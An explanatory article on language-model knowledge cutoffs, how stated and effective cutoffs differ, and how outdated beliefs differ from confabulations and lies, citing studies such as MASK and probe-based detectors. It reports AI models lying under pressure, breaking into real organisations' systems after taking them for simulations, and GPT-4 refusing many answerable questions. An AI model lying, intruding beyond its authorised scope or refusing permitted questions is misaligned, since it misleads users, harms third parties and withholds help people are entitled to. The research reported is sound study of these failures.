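# Knowledge cutoffs and outdated world models as a source of unforeseen AI harm

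## What a knowledge cutoff is and why deployed models run behind the world

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as the software agents that companies now use for coding and office work. Developers release a model months after its cutoff and keep it in service for a year or more. Meanwhile, laws, prices, software, medical guidance and officeholders change. A model can therefore recommend or take a step that would have been harmless at its cutoff but does harm when someone relies on it. Most of the evidence concerns wrong answers, and documented injuries are far rarer.

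During training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the correct token a little more probable. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that turn an input into an output. Over trillions of tokens, they come to hold a good deal of information about the world, because a model is better at completing "The governor of the central bank is" if its weights encode the governor's name. Researchers call this information parametric knowledge, to distinguish it from what the model reads while working. Parametric knowledge carries no reliable date stamps. A fact from a 2019 web page and its 2025 correction end up in the same weights, and the model is more likely to repeat the version that appeared more often.

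A shorter stage, post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions and decline some requests. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the vast majority of providers leave a model's weights unchanged after its release date. What a user types can affect the answers in that conversation, but it does not change the weights.

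Frozen weights fix a model's world model as well as the individual facts it learned. A system that plans needs a world model, which is the set of beliefs about how things are and what causes what that it uses to predict the results of an action. If a country lowers the threshold above which a transaction needs a permit, a model trained before the change will have the old number. It will also predict that a plan involving a transaction between the new threshold and the old one has no legal consequences.

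Four dates determine how out of date a model's answer is. The stated cutoff is the one the developer publishes. The effective cutoff is the date up to which the model's answers on a given subject are current, so it can vary by subject and may be much earlier for pension law than for football. The release date is when the public gets access, and the day of use is when somebody asks. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a layperson who takes tax advice from a model with a stated cutoff of 2023, unaware that its knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022. If that person asks in 2025, the answer is three years out of date, but anyone relying on the published cutoff would assume it was two.

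### Why the effective cutoff is often earlier than the stated one

Cheng and colleagues worked out how to find an effective cutoff without seeing a model's training data. They took 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well various models predicted the opening 512 tokens of every version, using perplexity, the standard measure of how surprising a model finds a text. For a text of N tokens,

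perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i | all earlier tokens) ).

A model that gave every actual token a probability of one in ten would score 10, and a lower score means the text is more familiar to the model. The researchers discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of scores for each month, averaged the rest, and rescaled the averages so that a model's lowest monthly average became 0 and its highest became 1. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

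Several models best predicted Wikipedia text from years before their stated cutoff. The RedPajama models were trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, yet they best predicted the versions from mid-2019. FalconRW was trained on web pages collected up to February 2023, but it best predicted versions from around January 2020. Within the Pythia and LLaMA families, larger and smaller models did best on versions from the same date.

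Much of the cause lies in how developers gather text. Most rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that copies a large part of the web at intervals. A crawl made in 2023 includes old pages that were still online, such as outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. FalconRW's developers excluded wikipedia.org, but its training data still contained Wikipedia text from such copies. The RedPajama data included an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia, but over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

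Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, did not reliably solve this problem, for two reasons. First, filters often missed near-copies. Cheng and colleagues found pairs that differed only in blank spaces or citation numbering, so many old versions of an article remained in the data. Second, filters that did remove copies could move the effective cutoff earlier. The Pile, an open training set, deliberately included its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it had a sharp effective cutoff at that month. Pythia models trained on a deduplicated Pile had a blurrier, earlier effective cutoff, because the stale copies in the web portion had more influence.

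The order in which duplicates are removed also matters. In RedPajama-V2, a later web dataset documented in *RedPajama* (2024), the developers deduplicated from the newest crawl to the oldest, keeping the newest copy of each repeated document. This can favour current text only when the filter recognises two versions as the same document, which filters often failed to do in the earlier datasets.

In *Dated Data*, Cheng and colleagues also ran the test on New York Times articles, 500 for each month, but for these the effective cutoff matched the stated one. Newspapers rarely rewrite old articles, whereas the training data contains many versions of an encyclopaedia entry or a statute, and old versions can outweigh the current one. A model may thus know about an election in the last month before its cutoff and still rely on a three-year-old version of a regulation. The comparison is a little uneven,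 because the newspaper test covered only models whose web data ended in 2020, and the Wikipedia sample contained only the pages that change most.

These are also old and mostly small models. Ai2, the institute that makes the open model Olmo, explains why in *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025). The researchers could check their estimates only where the training data was public. They ran the same analysis on some closed models but could not verify the results. Nobody outside the large companies can measure how much old text is in the training data of their current models.

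### What models' answers reveal about their cutoffs

Perplexity measures how familiar a model is with a wording, which is only a proxy for what it will answer. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models' answers directly. Its 1,713 questions, roughly seven for each week, were drawn from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025. Nobody could have answered them reliably before the events they asked about. A second model graded each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators. A changepoint-detection algorithm then searched the sequence of scores for dates at which a model's performance dropped abruptly.

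| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Drops in the model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | autumn 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

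Grok-4's scores stayed high until its stated cutoff and then fell sharply, as expected from a single, sharp cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from the following 22 months and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such models had a main round of training on older data and then a lighter update, which would give them several partial cutoffs. GPT-OSS-120B's scores dropped ten months before its stated cutoff.

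The partial cutoffs need some caution because eleven of the tested models, from nine developers, show their first drop within the same two-week period in February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have finished collecting data at the same time. Something in the questions, or in the news text available to crawlers from then on, would explain the shared timing at least as well. The later drops come at different times for different models and look more like real boundaries.

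The models' own statements were poor evidence of their cutoffs. Pęzik and colleagues had both a developer's date and a self-reported date for 23 models. Six models gave the same date as the developer, and the other 17 gave an earlier date, sometimes by two years or more. A model has no record of its own training to consult, so it answers a question about its cutoff based on the text and instructions it learned from.

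A stated cutoff can also understate what a model knows, because the model may hold some later information that it does not normally use. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it said there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They note that the model may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Low scores on questions about events after a cutoff may therefore partly reflect trained refusal, which is why Pęzik and colleagues tracked refusals separately.

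### What developers disclose, and the gap for models now in use

Developers do not all define cutoffs the same way. Anthropic's *Models overview* separates the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, from the "training data cutoff", the end of the broader range of data used. According to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on data through July 2025 but is most reliable only through January 2025. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's help page gives July 2025, while its comparison of current models gives February 2025, labeled only "knowledge cutoff". Pęzik and colleagues found no stated cutoff for 12 of their 35 models, including those of DeepSeek and Mistral. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish the date to warn users where answers become unreliable, and that it does not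 guarantee the absence of later data. The published dates also do not distinguish between subjects, which is where *Dated Data* found the largest errors.

The table below gives stated cutoffs and release dates for four models that developers' documentation listed during 2026. The cutoffs come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's page for Opus 4.5, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The release dates come from the same pages, except GPT-6 Astra's announcement date, which comes from LLM Reference, an independent catalogue. Each gap runs from the end of the stated cutoff month and is rounded to the nearest whole month.

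| Model | Stated cutoff | Release date | Gap at release | Gap on 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 2 months | 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | May 2025 (training data to August 2025) | 24 November 2025 | 6 months | 16 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 19 February 2026 (preview) | 13 months | 20 months |

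Paleka and colleagues charted stated cutoffs against release dates and found that the gap between them was shrinking. They considered this a nuisance because it leaves fewer recent events for testing a model's forecasts. Anthropic's two models in the table fit the trend. Gemini 3.1 Pro does not, and it has the same stated cutoff as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was released the previous summer.

A model's knowledge also keeps aging while it is in service, however short the gap was at release. Anthropic has promised not to retire Opus 5 before 24 July 2027, when its knowledge will be 14 months old. Amazon's cloud service will keep GPT-6 Astra until at least 8 September 2027, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, about 16 months after its cutoff. Older models have lasted longer. *LLM knowledge cutoff dates*, a private compilation, records that GPT-4o, which has an October 2023 cutoff, stayed in ChatGPT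 until February 2026. In June 2026 Anthropic's help page still listed Claude Opus 3, which was trained on data to August 2023.

Companies can shorten this period by moving customers to a successor. When Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026, it began automatically routing requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The November 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a June 2026 cutoff for the company's four latest models, but customers who built on an earlier Anthropic model keep its older cutoff until they switch.

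### Why developers do not simply keep the weights current

The most thorough remedy is to train again on newer text, but this is expensive and in effect produces a new model, which the developer has to post-train and test before release. Some customers also prefer that the weights not change. OpenAI offers fixed "snapshots" of its models so that performance and behaviour stay consistent, which is useful to a business that has tested its software against one version, but a fixed snapshot also keeps its outdated knowledge.

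Continuing to train an existing model on new text is cheaper than training a new one, but Pęzik and colleagues describe it as often impractical for large models and as risky because of catastrophic forgetting, in which new material can damage knowledge and abilities the model already had. They also report a comparison that suggests continued training can make a model less likely to decline questions it can't answer. The original Mistral Small refused nearly every question about events in 2025. A version that had undergone continued training scored zero on 81% of 252 questions from beyond its own cutoff, giving wrong answers where the original would mostly have declined. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and their post-training also differed, so the extra text may not be the cause.

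Editing single facts inside the weights seems to take even less work, but an edit does not by itself update the facts that depend on it. If a government falls, the cabinet, the budget and the likely fate of pending bills change along with the prime minister, so editing only the prime minister's name is not enough. The edit can also disturb some unrelated facts, because the same weights help store them.

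The remaining possibility is for a model to keep learning while people use it. In 2025, Paleka and colleagues treated continuous updates to commercial models as something companies might adopt one day. The fixed cutoff dates in the 2026 documentation suggest that this is not yet normal practice.

Developers have found it easier to add current facts to the text a model reads than to update its weights. Paleka and colleagues cite a leaked copy of the standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude app, in which Anthropic reportedly told a model with a November 2024 cutoff that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025. Adding such a sentence corrects one fact for every user with almost no effort. Developers cannot anticipate which of the thousands of other changes a user's question will depend on, so they rely on web search for those.

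## How an outdated belief differs from an invention, a lie and a misread situation

A model has an outdated belief when it acts on an answer that was right at its cutoff but is now wrong because the world has changed. Acting on it can mean answering a question, giving advice or taking a step in a plan, such as installing software. If the model looks up the new answer and uses that instead, the old one in its weights does no harm.

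Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, give an exact definition of the change in the world, which they call temporal drift. Let a(f, t) be the correct answer to question f at time t, and let τ be the model's cutoff. The fact has drifted for that model if

a(f, τ) ≠ a(f, now).

The same fact can therefore have drifted for a model trained to 2022 but not for one trained to 2024. A model asked about a drifted fact may decline to answer or guess, so its belief is outdated only if it still gives a(f, τ). In one of their examples, they asked Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small Meta model with a September 2022 cutoff, who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. It named Tom Wolf, who was governor at the cutoff. Josh Shapiro had replaced him in January 2023.

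A confabulation is an answer that was never true. Asked who coaches the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, the same model named Bilić, a name that appears nowhere in the researchers' list of the club's coaches. Any reliable record of the club's coaches, old or new, is enough to catch that error. Catching the outdated answer that Wolf is governor takes a source that is recent as well as reliable, because a newspaper from 2021 would also list him as governor. Elbadry and colleagues also found that the two errors look different inside the models.

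Researchers often group these errors together. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) treats outdated knowledge as one source of hallucination, alongside missing and contradictory training data. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for any wrong output that no change made while the model is running can correct, and gives models that lack information from after their cutoff as a clear case. A published hallucination rate may therefore combine outdated facts with inventions, and it shows how common each is only if the researchers report them separately. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) is more useful here because it tests outdated knowledge with a separate set of questions.

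A misread situation is a mistake about the model's setting, such as taking a live system for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes break-ins by the company's models at three real organisations largely to the models' false belief that the systems were part of a simulation. Newer training data would not usually correct this mistake, because the model needs accurate information about its surroundings. An outdated belief can still contribute to a misread situation. A model that assumes it is still the year of its cutoff could take a later date on a computer's clock as a sign that the scene is staged.

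### Four kinds of outdated belief

The simplest kind is a replaced fact, where a new answer has taken the place of the old one. For example, a model that doesn't know Pennsylvania has a new governor will address a resident's letter to the wrong person. All 1,342 facts in Elbadry and colleagues' dataset are of this kind, and they cover heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners. They are easy to test because Wikidata, a public database, records when one person or company took over from another.

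A missing item is something that did not exist or had not been discovered at the model's cutoff, such as a drug, a law or a software flaw. For example, someone asks a model which version of a photo-sharing program to install on a home server. The model recommends one that had no known problems at the cutoff, but researchers have since found a security hole in it.

A rule change alters what someone may do or the consequences of doing it. For example, a town that required permission for garden fences over 2 metres might start requiring it for fences over 1.5 metres. A model that still has the old limit will tell a resident that a 1.8-metre fence doesn't need permission.

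A changed regularity is a pattern between causes and effects that no longer holds. Clumsy spelling used to be a fair sign of a scam email. Now that scammers can write with language models, good spelling is weaker evidence that the sender is genuine, but a model that learned from older advice may still treat it as reassuring. Regularities also fit the formal definition less neatly, because Elbadry and colleagues assume that an answer stays the same for a period and then switches. That suits officeholders and statutes, but a pattern that weakens over several years has no single date of change, so people can reasonably disagree about when the belief became outdated.

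The missing item is the hardest to catch because nothing prompts the model to look for it. A model can learn to check who the governor is, since the office changes hands every few years, and it can look up a fence limit. In the software example, however, the model has no record of a flaw, just as it would if the program were sound. To find the problem, it would have to search for reports about the program since its cutoff, and in a longer plan it would have to do this for every component. A changed regularity can also go unnoticed, but it usually produces a run of failed predictions that somebody may spot.

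Much of this difficulty disappears when the user names the new thing. If a patient asks about a drug approved last year, the unfamiliar name gives the model a reason to search. If the patient asks only for the best treatment, the model may list the older drugs, and nothing in the list will look wrong. Tests of outdated knowledge mostly resemble the first case. Elbadry and colleagues named the office, club or company in every question, and Pęzik and colleagues used news questions that each referred to a particular event. Good scores on such questions are therefore weak evidence that a model would notice a missing item.

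### Honesty and accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure lying separately from error. It uses a standard definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to accept as true. A model lies when what it says differs from what it believes, and is inaccurate when what it believes is false.

Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs in the human sense, so the researchers used a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say something false. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). They asked the model about each proposition three times in neutral terms and, for yes-or-no propositions, added two related questions. If the answers conflicted,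 they recorded that the model had no belief.

In a separate conversation, the researchers gave the model a "pressure prompt", written by a person, that created a reason to say something false. Another language model then extracted the value each response committed to, and a program compared the values. When the researchers scored 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time. About a quarter of the examples skip the neutral questions because the prompt supplies the facts, and the scoring assumes that the model believes those facts.

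The results showed that knowing more did not make models more honest. GPT-4o had accurate beliefs in 78.6% of cases but lied in 44.5%. Grok 2 lied most often, in 63%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6%. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

Part of that fall comes from the scoring, which counts an answer as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief. Smaller models more often lack one. When Ren and colleagues excluded those cases, the negative correlation weakened. It disappeared on a stricter measure, for which they ran each pressure prompt ten times.

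Some newer models lie much less under pressure. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard that uses 500 unpublished examples, showed top honesty scores of about 96% in October 2026. The score is the share of responses that are not lies, so it includes evasive answers and cases where the model has no belief, which Scale Labs puts at roughly 25–35% of responses. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post previewing an independent replication, reports that most of the seven newer models tested still fit the old downward trend in honesty, but two were much more honest than the trend would predict. The post omits the figures, but the raw results are in the project's public online repository.

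An outdated but sincere answer is honest and inaccurate. The table applies MASK's definitions to the question of who governed Pennsylvania in 2024.

| Case | Model's belief | Model's statement | Honest? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current answer | Shapiro | Shapiro | Yes | Yes |
| Outdated belief | Wolf | Wolf | Yes | No |
| Invention | Someone who never held the office | The same name | Yes | No |
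| Lie | Shapiro | Wolf | No | Yes |

The outdated belief and the lie produce the same statement, and researchers can tell them apart only by asking neutral questions. The scoring does not separate an outdated belief from an invention, because it compares the belief only with what was true at one date. If the model invented a different name each time it was asked, the researchers would record no belief.

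MASK also provides little evidence about how often models' beliefs are outdated. Ren and colleagues tried to set their prompts in years that the training data covered, because a model given a later date might reasonably infer that circumstances had changed. They took the correct answers from two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had a person search the web only when the two disagreed. The benchmark could therefore mark an outdated belief as accurate if both models shared it. The lead researchers reviewed nearly every example by hand, which should have caught some of these errors.

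Developers now use the same definition in their safety testing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) defines deception as the rate at which a model knowingly makes false statements that it intends people to believe, and xAI measures it with a modified version of MASK. A model could score perfectly on that test and still tell a user that a repealed law is in force.

### Hard cases

Some answers were already out of date when the developer collected the training text. When Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-Chat who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique. Tuchel had left the club in December 2020, 21 months before the model's cutoff, so the answer doesn't meet the definition because it was already wrong at the cutoff.

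It makes more sense to use the effective cutoff for the subject, which Cheng and colleagues showed can be years earlier than the stated one. By that cutoff the belief is outdated, because it was once true, old documents would confirm it, and a current source would correct it. Terminology differs here too. Elbadry and colleagues call the Tuchel answer "stale recall" and the Wolf answer "obsolete-current", although "stale recall" would ordinarily describe both.

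The researchers treated errors about the past differently. When they asked the same model who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, it named the former owner, Toshiba, instead of Sharp. They classed this error as an anachronism because the correct answer had not changed since the cutoff. Since that answer was already available before the cutoff, a later cutoff alone would not necessarily fix the mistake.

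A model may also have reason to think its answer is out of date and not say so. Suppose it consistently answers "Wolf" under neutral questioning and tells a user that Wolf is governor, without mentioning that an election was due soon after its cutoff. Its statement matches its belief, so it has not lied under MASK's rules. In a discussion of *The MASK Benchmark* on the forum LessWrong, its developers acknowledged that the benchmark does not measure lies of omission, even though these also manipulate what a user believes. The model's belief about the governor is outdated, and not mentioning the election is a separate fault.

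The omission is more serious the more doubt the model has. If its belief is closer to "Wolf, unless he has been replaced", answering only "Wolf" overstates it. MASK does not measure this difference because it compares definite values, not degrees of confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* instead judges whether a response was appropriate given the information available to the model, so a wrong answer with suitable doubt can score differently from the same answer given with certainty.

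The remaining case is a model that states its cutoff but still asserts the old fact: "My knowledge ends in September 2022. The governor of Pennsylvania is Tom Wolf." The warning is true and gives the user a reason to check, but the second sentence is false. "Tom Wolf was governor in September 2022" would have been true. Similarly, *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of how AI assistants handle stored notes about their users, found that a model could recognise that a note was outdated without applying the updated information. The model reads those notes as text, so the result may not carry over to facts stored in its weights.

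Whether the model with the warning is lying depends again on what it believes. If it consistently answers "Wolf" when asked neutrally, it has an outdated belief and has failed to apply its own warning. If it consistently answers that it cannot know who is governor now, then telling the user that Wolf is governor contradicts its belief, and is a lie if the model intends the user to accept it. For an agent, the warning may make no practical difference, because an agent that records its cutoff in a log and then installs the flawed version of the photo program leaves the server just as exposed.

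## Whether a model can tell that its knowledge is out of date

A model can use a warning about its cutoff only if it can work out which of its answers the warning applies to. To do that, it needs to know today's date, its own cutoff, roughly how quickly a given kind of fact changes, and whether the particular fact has changed. Developers can put the date and the cutoff in a model's instructions, and a model can learn rates of change from its training text, but neither the two dates nor the training text shows whether a particular fact has changed since the cutoff.

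Neither better training nor closer inspection of the weights can reveal whether a particular fact has changed since a model's cutoff. Suppose a football club sacks its coach the week after the cutoff, and compare that with a history in which the club keeps him. The text up to the cutoff is the same in both histories, so the same training run produces the same weights, and the model does the same computation when a user asks who coaches the club. A detector that examines only the question and the model must therefore give the same verdict in both histories, and a yes-or-no verdict on whether the model's answer is out of date will be wrong in one of them.

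Such a detector can still estimate a probability, sometimes very accurately. Pennsylvania's constitution barred Tom Wolf from a third consecutive term, and the state was due to elect a new governor two months after Llama-2's September 2022 cutoff. A model that had learned both facts could be almost sure that Wolf would be out of office by 2024 without knowing who had replaced him. Sudden deaths and resignations usually can't be predicted this way. The main exception is when text from after the stated cutoff reached the training data. The model has then learned of the event, though it may not use that knowledge, as Paleka and colleagues suspected of GPT-4o.

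Researchers need an outside record to tell which answers are outdated. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024) checked models' answers against dated Wikidata entries.

### Today's date and the model's own cutoff

A model that isn't given the date has to guess the year from its training text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses two kinds of prompt to elicit that guess. One is a line for the model to complete, such as "Current month: May. Current day: Sunday. Current year:". The other puts "What is the date today?" among questions with fixed answers, such as when the Berlin Wall fell. A developer can remove the need to guess by copying the date from a computer's clock into the model's instructions.

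Developers can also state the cutoff, which helps because models often report one that is a year or more too early. They can also train a model to decline questions about later events. Pęzik and colleagues tested models on news questions and told each one to write "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Grok-4 declined 6.5% of questions about events up to late 2024 and 77% of those about events from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after its last drop in performance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99%. The training works less well for some models. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of the questions after its drop, and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, declined 13%.

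Unfamiliar details in the questions probably trigger these refusals. The question "Who is the governor of Pennsylvania?" has no such details, and the model has a well-practised answer to it, so a model that declines nearly every question about last month's news may still name the previous governor.

A model may not give the newest answer in its weights. For *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They scored models against the correct answer for every year using F1, which measures word overlap between two answers, here on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-2, which has a September 2022 cutoff, matched the answers for 2019 best. Its 70-billion-parameter version scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022 and 55.9 against whichever year's answer fitted best for each question.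 The second score is slightly inflated because a question with many past answers offers many chances of a match, but the model still often gave an answer that had once been right.

Telling the model the year recovered some of the loss. When the researchers added "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five worked examples to each question, the score against the 2022 answers rose from 17.2 to 27.4. Fine-tuning, a further round of training, raised it to 27.9 without a date in the question. The researchers fine-tuned on questions the model could already sometimes answer correctly, and the gains were no larger on test questions that resembled the training ones. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from newer knowledge already in the weights.

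Recent years were still harder than older ones. Of the six years that Zhao and colleagues tried, LLaMA-2 did best when they tuned it to 2019, probably because less text about the most recent facts had built up by the time Meta collected the data. They also found that fine-tuning on Natural Questions, an older set of search queries, shifted the model's answers towards 2017, so ordinary post-training data can also affect which year a model's answers reflect. LLaMA-2 is a 2023 model, and these effects may be smaller in current models.

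Giving the model today's date therefore steers it towards the newest answer it has and lets it work out how long ago its cutoff was, but it doesn't add any facts from after the cutoff. LLaMA-2 could move from its 2019 answer to its 2022 answer because both were in its weights, but if a user told it that the year was 2026, it would have no 2026 answer to move to. The date also doesn't identify which answers are out of date. Prompting for 2022 even lowered the score against the best-fitting year slightly, from 55.9 to 54.1, so the model replaced a few answers that had once been right with worse ones.

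### How long facts last

To judge whether an answer is out of date, a model also needs to know how long facts of that kind usually last. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained a small language model to predict this. Given the statement that the last Summer Olympics took place in Athens, for example, the model should predict four years. Much of the training data came from Wikidata records of when one answer replaced another. On changing facts that answer real search queries, 65% of the model's predictions fell within three years of the truth, compared with 11% for a baseline that always guessed the average.

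They then applied the predictions to two question-answering systems whose knowledge dated from 2018, using 322 questions with known answers for 2021. The answers to 157 of them had changed. One system, T5, answered from its weights, and the other, DPR, looked things up in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. T5 got 36.0% right against the 2018 answers but only 17.4% against the 2021 answers, and it was no less confident. Zhang and Choi corrected the confidence by multiplying it by the estimated probability that the fact would outlast the gap:

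adjusted confidence = original confidence × P(d ≥ m),

where d is how long the fact stays true and m is the time since training.

This roughly halved T5's calibration error, the average difference between how confident a system is and how often it is right, from 0.265 to 0.131. When the researchers instead used the 2021 answers to set the confidence to zero for every changed fact, the error was only slightly lower, at 0.116. Most of the duration model's gain came from lowering confidence in general, since subtracting the same amount from every answer's confidence brought the error down to 0.180.

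The adjustment did not help T5 distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This ability is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a system is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. T5 scored 0.766 before the adjustment and 0.765 after it, and DPR improved only from 0.629 to 0.654.

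Part of the difficulty is that a duration estimate describes how long a kind of fact usually stays true, so it can be wrong about a particular fact. Zhang and Choi point out that something expected to change once a decade may change after a year, and their system would then stay confident in the outdated answer. They also left out the date on which each answer became true, so a governor in an eighth year of office gets the same estimate as one who has just taken over. Typical durations can change too, as with the world's tallest building, which has been surpassed more often as technology has advanced.

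A model can also be too cautious. In Zhang and Choi's tests, GPT-4 declined to answer 95% of the questions whose answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, but it also declined 79% of the questions whose answers had stayed the same.

Later models are reasonably good at recognising which questions have changing answers. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) collected 4,757 questions, most of them real queries to an AI assistant, and had linguists label each one "evergreen" or "mutable". They then asked twelve models to make the same judgment in seven languages. On a version of F1 with a maximum of 1, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.875 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.807, compared with 0.637 for random guessing. A small classifier they trained for the task scored 0.906, so developers can add this ability with little compute.

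The models' confidence reflected these judgments only weakly. In a sample of 400 questions, perplexity and entropy, another measure of uncertainty, had correlations between 0.17 and 0.35 with the linguists' labels. A model may therefore classify a question as mutable when asked directly, yet show little extra uncertainty when answering it.

Knowing that the answer to a question can change doesn't show whether a given answer is right. Pletenev and colleagues used their classifier's evergreen score to predict which questions Llama 3.1 8B would answer correctly in six standard question sets, and the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. This is a poor test for outdated answers, because some of the reference answers are outdated. Natural Questions lists Beijing as the host of the next Winter Olympics, so a model that repeated this would be marked correct. Pletenev and colleagues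 gave Milan as the answer for 2025, which went out of date when the Milan games took place in February 2026. The Olympic host changes on a schedule, but they also list less predictable changes, such as South Africa overtaking Nigeria as Africa's largest economy.

### Confidence as a sign of an outdated answer

Elbadry and colleagues looked for signs of staleness in the models' computations. They turned their 1,342 facts into 3,511 questions, each naming a year, and asked six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. They compared each answer with Wikidata's dated list of holders and analysed five groups of answers. The table gives the counts for two of the models.

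| Group | What the model answered | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | The right name, for a fact that had not changed since the cutoff | 279 | 763 |
| Anachronism | Someone who left before the cutoff, for a fact that had not changed since | 130 | 545 |
| Stale recall | Someone who left before the cutoff, for a fact that had changed again since | 190 | 71 |
| Obsolete-current | The holder at the cutoff, whom someone else had since replaced | 165 | 56 |
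| Confabulation | A name that matched nobody on the list | 864 | 135 |

Most of the remaining answers were other errors about unchanged facts. The researchers used these errors to balance the training data for their detector but didn't analyse them separately.

Most existing detectors treat uncertainty as a warning sign. One common measure is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token:

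entropy = −Σ p(w) ln p(w),

where the sum runs over every possible token w. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for confabulations, so the stale answers looked less doubtful than the invented ones.

A filter based on entropy therefore misses many stale-recall answers. With the threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy, an average of 55% of them passed, ranging from 37% for Llama-3.1 to 72% for Qwen-2.5, though the Qwen figure rests on only 18 answers. On average, 31% of the stale answers had higher confidence than the median correct answer. The study's definition of stale recall covers people who had already left before the cutoff, like Thomas Tuchel at Paris Saint-Germain, so the 55% does not include "Wolf", which was the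 right answer at the cutoff.

The researchers then tested eleven existing detectors on a different task, separating questions whose answers had changed since the cutoff from those whose answers had not. Averaged over the six models, the detectors had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.57, close to chance. One detector, semantic entropy, samples several answers to a question and checks whether they agree in meaning. It misses outdated answers because the model gives the same outdated name each time.

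The task partly explains these scores. Confidence detectors are meant to predict whether a model's answer is wrong, but the label here records whether the correct answer has changed. The models also got many unchanged facts wrong. Llama-2 gave 279 correct answers about unchanged facts and 1,611 other wrong ones, so its low confidence would have been spread across both changed and unchanged facts. The results show that confidence is a poor way to tell whether a fact has changed, but not that it is useless for catching errors.

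### A detector trained on changed facts

Elbadry and colleagues built their own detector, a linear probe. This simple classifier computes a score as a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's hidden state, which the model passes from one layer to the next. They trained a separate probe for each model on questions labeled by whether the answer had changed since that model's cutoff, and tested each probe on facts left out of its training data.

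A probe could do well on such a test by detecting only the year in the question. The answer to a question about 2015 cannot have changed after a 2022 cutoff, and the later the year, the more time the answer has had to change. The researchers therefore also scored the probes on only the questions about years at least one year after the cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, later years only |
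|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | September 2022 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
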